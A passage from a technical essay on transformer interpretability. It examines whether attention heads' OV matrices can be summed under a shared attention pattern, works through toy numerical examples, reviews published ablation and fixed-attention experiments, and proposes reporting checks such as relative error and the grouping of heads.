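| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The layer's output is 7.4. The OV weights add up to 1, so under a shared pattern the layer simply outputs that pattern's average of the two tokens:

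| Shared pattern | Attention to the first token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three heads | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1's | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Head 3's | 0.3 | −0.1 |

No shared pattern $B$ can produce 7.4, because any weighted average of 2 and −1 lies between those two numbers.

Heads 1 and 2 have the same pattern. Merging only those two gives one head with an OV weight of 5, which outputs 7.0. Head 3 still adds 0.4, so the total is still 7.4. Giving all the heads the same pattern changes the total only because it changes head 3's pattern. With head 1's pattern, head 3 outputs −4 × 1.4 = −5.6 instead of 0.4, and the total falls by 6.

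The mean in the table is taken over the attention weights. Averaging the scores before the softmax is a different intervention. Here it puts a weight of 0.66 on the first token and gives 0.97.

### What freezing, swapping and ablating isolate

Three other interventions are easy to confuse with this one. Applied to the same three heads, they give very different numbers.

| Intervention | Output | What it isolates |
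|---|---|---|
| Freeze each head's own pattern and raise the first token from 2 to 3 | 10.2 | how content passes through the patterns the heads actually have |
| Swap the patterns of heads 1 and 3 | −3.1 | which pattern goes with which OV weight |
| Remove head 3 | 7.0 | what the head adds from where it attends |
| Give all heads the mean pattern | 0.9 | what remains when the heads attend alike |

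With the attention patterns frozen, the layer's output is a linear function of the tokens, here $2.8x_1 - 1.8x_2$. The coefficients add to 1, the summed OV weight, so changing both tokens by the same amount changes the output by that amount. But changing only the first token changes the output by 2.8 times that token's change, whereas under a shared pattern its coefficient could be at most 1.

Researchers mostly freeze attention patterns to find the route by which one component affects another. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes an ablation that, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, reuses attention weights saved from an earlier run. Removing a head can then change the values in later layers but not where later heads attend. Ordinary ablation gave similar results in the 2025 study.

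The route can matter a great deal, though. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, to label handwritten characters. Each input has two characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. On test inputs where the right label stood next to an unrelated character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues then ablated the first layer but protected different parts of the second layer from the effects:

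- With the second layer's patterns and values both preserved, accuracy stayed at 98.5%.
- When the ablation could reach only the values, accuracy fell to 59.3%.
- When it could reach only the keys, accuracy fell to 57.5%.
- When it could reach only the queries, accuracy was 95.4%.

Chance is 50%, so the second layer depends on the first both for where it attends and for what information it moves. Testing only with frozen attention patterns would have missed the effect through the keys.

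Swapping attention patterns between heads directly tests whether it matters which head has which pattern. As in the earlier two-head layer, the summed view gives the same prediction before and after the swap, here 0.9, while the true output changes from 7.4 to −3.1. Swapping the patterns of heads 1 and 2, however, changes nothing.

One might expect swapping OV matrices to be a separate experiment, but it is the same one. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, prove a more general equivalence. Suppose head $h$ attends with a mixture of all the heads' patterns, $\sum_j C_{hj} A^j$, where the numbers $C_{hj}$ are fixed. Reordering the sum gives

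$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_j C_{hj} A^j\Big) X W^h = \sum_j A^j X \Big(\sum_h C_{hj} W^h\Big)$$

so mixing the patterns has the same effect as leaving them alone and mixing the OV matrices. If every $C_{hj}$ is $1/H$, all heads attend with the mean pattern on the left, and on the right each head keeps its own pattern but has the average OV matrix. The shared-pattern counterfactual with the mean pattern therefore removes the heads' differences in what they write just as much as their differences in where they attend.

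Ablation can mislead about the effect of a shared pattern. Head 3 looks unimportant because removing it lowers the output of 7.4 by only 0.4. It contributes little because it attends where the two tokens nearly cancel out, even though its OV weight is the largest of the three. A shared pattern changes where it attends, and the output falls sharply.

### Constant patterns in trained encoders

In the best-known experiment with replaced patterns, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*) studied two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions. For each head, they averaged the attention weights, entry by entry, over many unlabeled texts and used this constant pattern for every input. They retrained only a classifier on top of the model.

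Replacing the patterns of all heads lowered performance on six language tasks by 8% on average, and never by more than 20%. Replacing the patterns of only half the heads caused almost no loss, and sometimes a small gain. Performance fell more when the models had to fill in masked words, the task they were originally trained on. Hassid and colleagues suspect this is because the models are more specialized in that task.

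This result doesn't show that heads can share a pattern. Each head kept its own constant, so the intervention removed the dependence on the input and preserved the average differences between heads. Two of the controls come closer. One used the identity matrix, so that every token attended only to itself. The other used a fixed matrix whose weights are largest on the current token and decrease with distance (a Toeplitz matrix), and Hassid and colleagues describe no variation of it between heads. For the smaller RoBERTa, the scores on three of the six tasks were:

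| Attention patterns | Judging grammaticality | Inference between sentences | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Each head's own constant | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Toeplitz matrix | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Identity matrix | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Heads removed | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

When every head's attention pattern is the identity matrix, each attention layer adds exactly $XW_{\text{sum}}$, apart from biases. This intervention performed no better than removing the heads. The Toeplitz matrix gave a clear improvement only on names, where a word's neighbors are informative. Results were similar for the larger RoBERTa.

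These come closest to directly testing the shared-pattern counterfactual in a trained model, and they suggest that the summed matrices are of little use on their own. But neither shared matrix resembles the heads' usual attention patterns, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.31 could arise because the heads share a pattern or because the pattern is a bad one. Giving all heads in a layer the average of their constants would separate the two causes. Hassid and colleagues did not include this control, and no published experiment seems to have measured the effect of giving all heads of a layer in a trained language model their mean pattern.

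### Average attention during training

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced both the attention pattern and the value vectors with averages. They measured how strongly each head attends, on average over a corpus, from one kind of token to another, for instance from "was" to "October". To predict a head's output on a new text, they took these averages for the tokens present, rescaled them to add up to 1, and multiplied each by the average value vector for that kind of token. The prediction does not depend on word order or on anything that a token's vector has picked up from its context.

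They replaced the output of every head with this prediction in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They did this only for the 1,000 most frequent token types, which make up 65% of the text. Up to about training step 100, the replacement changed the loss by at most a few thousandths of a nat, although training had already lowered the loss by more than three nats. The replacement's effect on the loss began to grow around step 128, rose sharply as induction heads formed, and kept growing until the end of training.

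The summed view may be nearly right early in training. Adler and colleagues found that at the start, a head's attention differs by a factor of only about 1.5 between kinds of token, and that the average patterns hardly change until step 128. By the end of training, the factor exceeds 20, and some heads have become far more selective than others. If all heads attend almost evenly early on, the layer's output should be close to the average visible token times $W_{\text{sum}}$. Adler and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they gave every head its own averages and never a common one. It would fail if large, opposed OV matrices amplified the small differences between patterns.

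The later gap is harder to interpret. Adler and colleagues split a head's deviation from its prediction into two sources. The head may attend to different tokens than it does on average, or the tokens may contain information specific to the text. The substitution removes both, so the growing loss doesn't show how much depends on the patterns alone. It also doesn't measure the remainder, which concerns differences between heads.

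### Models trained with fixed patterns

A model trained with fixed attention patterns from the start can adjust all its other weights to them. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained such language models with about 500 million parameters. They computed the queries and keys from a fixed sequence instead of the input, using either random vectors or the first 2,048 tokens of a web text collection, passed through the model's own layers. The patterns are therefore the same for every input, but they still differ between heads because each head has its own query and key weights.

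| Model | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Patterns from fixed text, all layers | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Patterns from random vectors, all layers | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| Patterns from fixed text, every second layer | 52.6% | 38.5 | 20.3% |
| Patterns from random vectors, every second layer | 49.8% | 39.3 | 22.0% |

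The small drop in the first column is weak evidence that fixed patterns do little harm, because random guessing already scores 39.9% there and the standard model scores only 12 points higher. The harm is clearer on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell almost to zero when all layers had fixed patterns and mostly recovered when every second layer had normal attention. A model therefore needs some patterns that respond to the text, but not in every layer.

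Xue and colleagues also measured head diversity, the standard deviation of each attention weight across the heads of a layer, averaged over positions. It would be zero if all the heads had the same attention pattern. They did not force it to zero, so their results don't show whether heads need to differ.

If an experimenter trained a layer with one pattern for all heads, training would shape $W_{\text{sum}}$ directly, and the division into heads would be meaningless. Hassid and colleagues list a similar model, FNet (2021), among several attention-free models with competitive performance. In FNet, a fixed matrix replaced the attention matrix throughout pretraining. Its success shows only that a network can learn to do without separate patterns. When a layer is trained with separate patterns, its OV matrices develop to work with those patterns, and the sum of the matrices may be useless without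 them.

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes a procedure that falls between the two kinds of experiment. It trains a model normally for a while, measures attention on sample inputs, gives selected heads fixed patterns, and resumes training. Because the value and output weights can still change after the switch, good final performance would not show that the old patterns were unnecessary when they were replaced.

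Xiao and colleagues did the opposite and let heads use each other's patterns. The equivalence with mixed OV matrices requires fixed mixing numbers, so it doesn't apply to their models, which compute a new mixture for every pair of tokens. In one example they traced, a model with 6.9 billion parameters is told that Michelle has a burger, Helen a papaya and Carol a cannon, and the prompt ends with "Michelle owns a kind of". In layer 16, head 11's OV matrix maps objects to their categories, such as "burger" to "food", but its own pattern gives more weight to "cannon". Heads 2 and 17 attend to "burger", and the mixing passes their attention weights to head 11, which then writes the right category.

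Head 2's own OV matrix tends to copy, which would be the wrong operation here, so the model reduces that head's attention weight. The example shows why the pairing of attention patterns with OV matrices matters. Before the mixing, the layer already contained the right pattern and the right OV matrix, but the pattern belonged to heads with the wrong OV matrices. This is a single example from a model that learned to mix patterns during training, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone exchanged patterns in an ordinary model.

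### Sharpening one head

Heads can look so similar that giving them all the same pattern seems safe, as in the second layer of Singh and colleagues' character-labeling model. On average, each of its eight heads puts about 0.8 of its attention on the right label. To see what the heads write, Singh and colleagues left only one head in that layer active at a time and set how it divided its attention between the right and the wrong label. For every head, the model chose the right label more often when that label received more attention, so all eight copy labels.

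Singh and colleagues then asked why the heads don't put all their attention on the right label. They sharpened one head's attention by lowering the temperature of its softmax, which enlarges the differences between scores, and restricted it to the label tokens. Sharpening the head improved performance when it was the only active head in its layer, but often made the model worse when all eight heads were active.

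This can happen even though the heads' outputs add up. In the invented example below, each number is the right label's score minus the wrong label's, so the model is correct when the total is positive.

| Sequence | One head, normal | Same head, sharpened | Other heads | Total, normal | Total, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

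Sharpening raises the head's own number of correct answers from one to two but lowers the full layer's from three to two. In sequence B, the head attends mostly to the wrong label, and sharpening increases this error until the other heads no longer outweigh it. In sequences A and C, the total was already positive, so the head's improvement adds no correct answers.

Singh and colleagues call these interactions "non-additive" and suggest they are a sign of superposition, since eight small heads have to store associations for 12,800 classes of characters. They call this suggestion speculative and the evidence preliminary. The example shows that accuracy can change non-additively without any unusual interaction inside the layer, so the sharpening result is weak evidence for superposition in particular.

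The result is better evidence against judging heads by their average patterns. On individual sequences, the heads' patterns often differed considerably, and those differences may be what allows one head to correct another. Giving all eight heads the same pattern would remove those differences. Singh and colleagues did not try this, and sharpening one head is a different change, but their result is a reason to compare patterns on each input before treating heads as a pattern group.

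### Choosing the pattern and reading the result

A shared-pattern experiment must use a particular pattern $B$ for every head, and no choice is neutral. A uniform pattern discards everything the layer has learned about where to attend. Using one head's pattern leaves that head unchanged and alters only the others. Averaging the patterns treats the heads equally but can produce a pattern that no head uses. For example, if one head attends only to the first token and another only to the second, their mean attends half to each.

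Averaging over many inputs loses further information. Hassid and colleagues' constants preserve only positional information, while Adler and colleagues' averages preserve the kinds of token but not their order. Neither can reproduce an induction head, because what it attends to depends on the text.

Hassid and colleagues found that it made almost no difference which texts the constants came from. With constants from the sentence-inference dataset, the smaller RoBERTa's scores on the other tasks changed by 0.01 at most. Adler and colleagues found large differences when they used average attention to predict how the average vector for each kind of token changes from layer to layer in GPT-2. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.907 with the true vectors. This fell to 0.786 when every kind of token attended in the same average way, and to 0.672 when each received the attention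 of some other kind. If a specific but wrong pattern also does more harm than an average one across heads, imposing one head's pattern on the rest will often look worse than imposing the mean.

The effect of replacing a head's activation with its mean can depend on which prompts are averaged. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses two means, one over the prompts under evaluation and the other over separate control prompts without a repeated name. The two replacements measure different things, because a mean over the evaluation prompts retains whatever those prompts have in common. The paper also warns that when researchers select a head because replacing it has a large effect, the size of that effect is not independent evidence. The same would apply to heads chosen for a shared-pattern test because merging them had looked harmless.

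Another limit is that the altered layer produces vectors that the rest of the network never received in training. In the three-head example, the output falls from 7.4 to 0.9, and a later layer may respond to such an unfamiliar value in ways that reveal little about how the network normally works. In Xue and colleagues' models with alternating layers, removing the layers with random fixed patterns after training raised perplexity from 39.3 to about 20,000. Removing half of the layers is a harsher change than altering their patterns, but it illustrates that a trained network can depend on something a network could learn to do without.

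A partial replacement is gentler. If every head moves a fraction $t$ of the way from its own pattern to $B$, the layer's output is

$$(1-t)\,Y + t\,B X W_{\text{sum}}$$

Moving a tenth of the way to the mean pattern in the three-head example gives 6.75. The output changes linearly with the step size, so a small step changes it in the same direction as full replacement but keeps the input to later layers close to normal. Hassid and colleagues used a similar mixture, with a learned $t$ for each head, to decide which heads to replace first.

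Later layers can also compensate, as they do after ablation, so a small change in the final prediction doesn't prove that the heads' differences were unimportant. When an experimenter changes every layer at once, each layer after the first receives an already altered input $X$, and errors build up. In Adler and colleagues' predictions, a single layer added an error of only about 0.02 to 0.03 in cosine similarity, but the error accumulated with depth, and most of it came from the feed-forward layers. To find out what a shared pattern does to one layer, the experimenter has to give the normal and altered versions of the layer the same input and compare their outputs directly.

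## How to report the difference between the two views

The phrase "the OV matrix of layer 10" can mean one head's matrix, the sum over a few heads, or the sum over all of them. Each matrix describes the layer only when combined with an attention pattern, and the choice of pattern can change the result as much as the choice of matrix.

No published reporting standard seems to cover these choices. The closest precedent is *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, a page in Mechanistic Validity's online catalog of tests for claims about mechanisms. According to the page, analyzing a head's QK matrix establishes which attention pattern the weights favor, but not whether the head attends that way on given texts. The page covers one head at a time, and the checklist below extends the idea to groups of heads and whole layers. The checklist is a proposal, though parts of it come from published work.

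| Item | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | one head's OV matrix, a group's sum, or $W_{\text{sum}}$ | proposal |
| Pattern | the head's own, the mean of a group or layer, or an imposed one | proposal |
| Inputs | which texts, and which positions in them | common practice in circuit studies |
| Remainder | its size relative to the layer's output | published measure, applied here to summed heads |
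| Predictions | how they change when the summed view replaces the layer's output | published measure, applied here to summed heads |
| Baseline | how similar random matrices of the same shape would be | published |

### The relative error

Let $\hat Y$ be the output according to a summed description, such as $A_{\text{mean}} X W_{\text{sum}}$. Its relative error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\|Y - \hat Y\|}{\|Y\|}$$

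where $\|\cdot\|$ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. With the mean pattern, the numerator is the size of the remainder. An error of 0 means that the description is exact, and an error of 1 is no better than assuming that the layer writes nothing. The opposed regression heads have an error of about 1. The error can also exceed 1. In the invented example with heads 10.0 and 10.7, the summed view gave 0.3 when the true effect was −1.2, an error of 1.25.

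*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses the same ratio to measure how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations in GPT-2 small. It calls the ratio a normalized mean squared error, although the ratio isn't squared. A ratio of 0.3 would become 0.09 if squared, so a report should include its formula.

The error should cover only the positions that the claim is about. At the first position, all heads in a causal model attend to the same token, so the error is always zero. Including that position makes the summed view look more accurate.

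A large constant output can hide a serious error. Suppose a layer always writes 10 in one direction and, depending on the text, writes 1 or −1 equally often in another. A summed description that includes the 10 but omits the second direction has a relative error of only 0.10, even though it contains nothing that depends on the text. If we subtract the layer's average output from both $Y$ and $\hat Y$, the error rises to 1. This can easily happen in practice, because the summed matrix correctly describes what a layer does with whatever the visible tokens have in common. It is best to report the error both before and after subtracting the average.

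### Why a small error can matter downstream

Later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error $\delta$ in a layer's output at one position, the change in the model's predictions is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta H \delta^\top$$

where $H$ is a matrix of sensitivities. The change is measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, an error of 0.1 in the first direction changes the predictions by 0.5. An error of 0.7 in the second changes them by only about 0.25.

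*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a study of compressed lookup tables in language models, uses an approximation of this kind. It also tested the effect of direction by adding errors of equal size to the table rows that a Qwen model looks up. Errors along the 16 strongest directions of the value weights changed what the model read from the table 1.6 times as much as errors along the 16 weakest, but changed the predictions 0.92 times as much.

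In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) removed narrow signals from the residual stream, most of them along a single direction that a head's QK matrix reads. The residual vectors before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and almost the same length, so the relative error was about 0.14. Performance on the indirect-object task still changed substantially, and removing random signals had much weaker effects.

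Systematic errors can also change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions significantly more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The gap generally narrowed when the random directions resembled the variation in real activations, and in layer 6 it almost disappeared. The remainder is also systematic, because it comes from the way heads' patterns and OV matrices vary together, so its effect can't be safely judged from its size alone.

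To measure the effect on predictions, one can replace only this layer's output with $\hat Y$, let the rest of the model run normally, and record how much the prediction loss rises. *Tokenized SAEs* divides the increase by the original loss, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 counts as 0.1. The relative error is still needed alongside this number, because later layers may compensate for a large remainder, and an average over ordinary text may hide an error that matters on only a few tokens.

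### Forming pattern groups

Comparing attention patterns is not enough to decide which heads to add together, as the opposed regression heads illustrate. A better procedure, also a proposal, measures what merging heads does to the output. For any division of the heads into groups, let

$$\hat Y = \sum_g A_g X W_g$$

where $A_g$ is the mean pattern of group $g$ and $W_g$ is the sum of its OV matrices. Start with every head in a group of its own, where the error is zero. Try merging each pair of groups, keep the merger with the lowest relative error, and repeat until only one group is left. $\hat Y$ is then the summed view with the average pattern. A layer with twelve heads takes eleven mergers, which trace a curve from the per-head view to the summed view. In the three-head layer used earlier to illustrate shared patterns, merging heads 1 and 2 costs nothing, and adding head 3 raises the error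 to 0.88.

The error can be low even when heads do not form a pattern group. Heads with the same OV matrix can be merged without error even if they attend to different tokens, and the errors of two groups can cancel. The analyst should therefore also check each group's output separately and report how much attention would have to move to turn one head's pattern into another's.

If the analyst also claims that the heads in a group read or write similar things, the claim needs a random baseline. For the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues derived the mean and standard deviation of chance overlaps. In GPT-2 small these are 5.3 and about 0.11, so an overlap of 6 would look highly significant. They warn against testing significance this way, because even the observed distribution closest to the random one has a noticeably different spread. They recommend a baseline that uses the model's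 own weights, which other pairs of heads in the same model could supply.

Choosing the error at which to stop merging takes judgment. Franco and colleagues made a similar choice when they set a threshold for strong attention. They multiplied each attention weight by the number of visible tokens, so that perfectly even attention gives 1. In three models, the distribution of these values had a bend between 1.5 and 2.5, and they chose thresholds from this range, which they describe as a heuristic. For pattern groups, the natural place to stop is just before the error rises sharply. If the error rises gradually, the layer has no clear groups, and the report should state this.

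Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how to check whether a conclusion holds when a threshold changes. They study circuits made of links between components, and use a threshold to choose which links to remove. For each model, they used only a control condition to pick one of eleven candidate thresholds, then applied it to all conditions. Switching to the next higher or lower candidate made the circuits two to three times larger or smaller. But the result they cared about, how well links found on one kind of input work on other kinds, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

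For pattern groups, one could choose the threshold on one set of texts, form the groups on another, and repeat with the threshold halved and doubled. The groups may change, but the claim should hold at all three thresholds. Random groups of the same sizes provide a control, because any grouping would give a low error in a layer whose heads all write little of importance.

### Rewriting a faulty claim

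The claim "This layer's OV matrix copies tokens" is faulty when the layer has several heads, because it doesn't say which OV matrix or attention pattern it means. Suppose a layer has three heads, and the name "Mary" occurs earlier in the prompt. The heads would add 4, 2 and −3 to the name's score if each gave it full attention. Their attention weights on the name are instead 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and no other token affects the score, so the layer adds 2.4 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 3.1. The summed OV effect is also positive, at 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, so the claim looks right even though one head suppresses the name.

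Three accurate claims could replace it:

- **A head:** On this prompt, head 1 gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6, and its OV matrix raises the score of the name it attends to.
- **A pattern group:** Heads 1 and 2 attend to "Mary" with similar weights, and the sum of their OV matrices raises its score. Treating them as one head changes the layer's contribution to the score by 3%.
- **The shared-pattern counterfactual:** If all three heads attended with their mean pattern, the layer would add 1.2 to the score of "Mary". The real layer adds 3.1.

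| Claim about | OV effect at full attention | Attention to "Mary" | Layer's total under this description | Relative error | Factor by which the odds of "Mary" rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | 0.60 (its own) | 3.1 | 0 | 22 |
| Heads 1 and 2 | 6 | 0.55 (their mean) | 3.0 | 0.03 | 20 |
| All heads, shared pattern | 3 | 0.40 (mean of all) | 1.2 | 0.61 | 3.3 |

Heads outside the claim keep their own patterns. The last column gives the effect on the prediction, assuming that nothing later changes the score. Adding $s$ to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by $e^s$. The third claim is exact for the altered layer, and the error of 0.61 measures how far that layer is from the real one. In a real model, the errors would cover whole output vectors and many prompts.

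### Results that change with the unit of analysis

Several studies from 2026 measured how much a circuit depends on the choices made in finding it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two levels of detail in five language models on six tasks, including addition and indirect-object identification. The coarse units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, at most 1,188 per model, and the fine units were individual feed-forward neurons, at least 229,376 per model. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

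| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

These figures come from EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. A second method, RelP, gave the same contrast. Someone who analyzed heads and blocks would conclude that a task uses nearly the same circuit every time, while someone who analyzed neurons would conclude that the circuit varies but is specific to the task. The coarse result is weaker evidence about heads than about blocks, though, because 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were feed-forward blocks.

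The choice of method also mattered. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared units divided by the number found in either circuit. At the coarse level, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. A method's settings can have a similar effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how EAP-IG combines scores and replaces activations, and the overlap with the median circuit fell to 0.086 on a task about comparing numbers.

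Agreement is better for the most important heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with several methods. The top ten heads from EAP-IG all belonged to the known 26-head indirect-object circuit, and so did the top ten from a method that uses paraphrases instead of altered prompts. But the two lists need not contain the same heads.

The circuit found can also depend on the inputs, but a different circuit doesn't always mean a different mechanism. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task with rare, common or in-between tokens, and extracted 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits from the same model and frequency range overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model, and pairs from different ranges overlapped slightly less. Yet links found in only one condition improved accuracy in the others by 81–97% as much as in their own. Makou and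 colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. The same procedure did detect a difference in small transformers that they had trained to follow two different rules.

They also found that naming a component is a broader claim than naming particular links from it. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the links common to all conditions, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing link of the components involved. A set of heads can therefore be enough even when a particular set of their links is not.

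Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters depending on whether the right name came first or second, while in Pythia-160M they clustered by wording. Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both GPT-2 clusters but received very different signals. When the right name came second, for example, the signals marked it as the second item in a pair. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive because a language model wrote them. Makou and colleagues also point out that the study didn't test whether each cluster's circuit works on the other's prompts. Still, a statement about what makes head 9.9 attend to a name should specify the name order. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also recommends analyzing different prompt templates separately.

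### Is the per-head sum enough?

A second, approximate description can be useful because analysts usually describe only a few heads, and the per-head sum is exact only when it includes all of them. If a report gave every head's OV matrix and its pattern on every input, the second description would be needless, because readers could compute the summed matrix, the groups and the remainder themselves.

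Even when the heads' contributions sum exactly, an individual head's share may not be meaningful. When heads attend almost alike, their sum is more reliable to report than their individual shares. Quantities that depend on the whole layer, such as effective subspace attention, also require summing over heads, but using each head's own attention pattern.

The objection holds for narrow claims. Someone who writes only that head 10.7 suppresses predicted tokens doesn't need to report $W_{\text{sum}}$. But anyone who uses $W_{\text{sum}}$ to describe a whole layer has already added the heads together, and readers can't tell whether that description fits the layer as it runs unless they know the size of the remainder.
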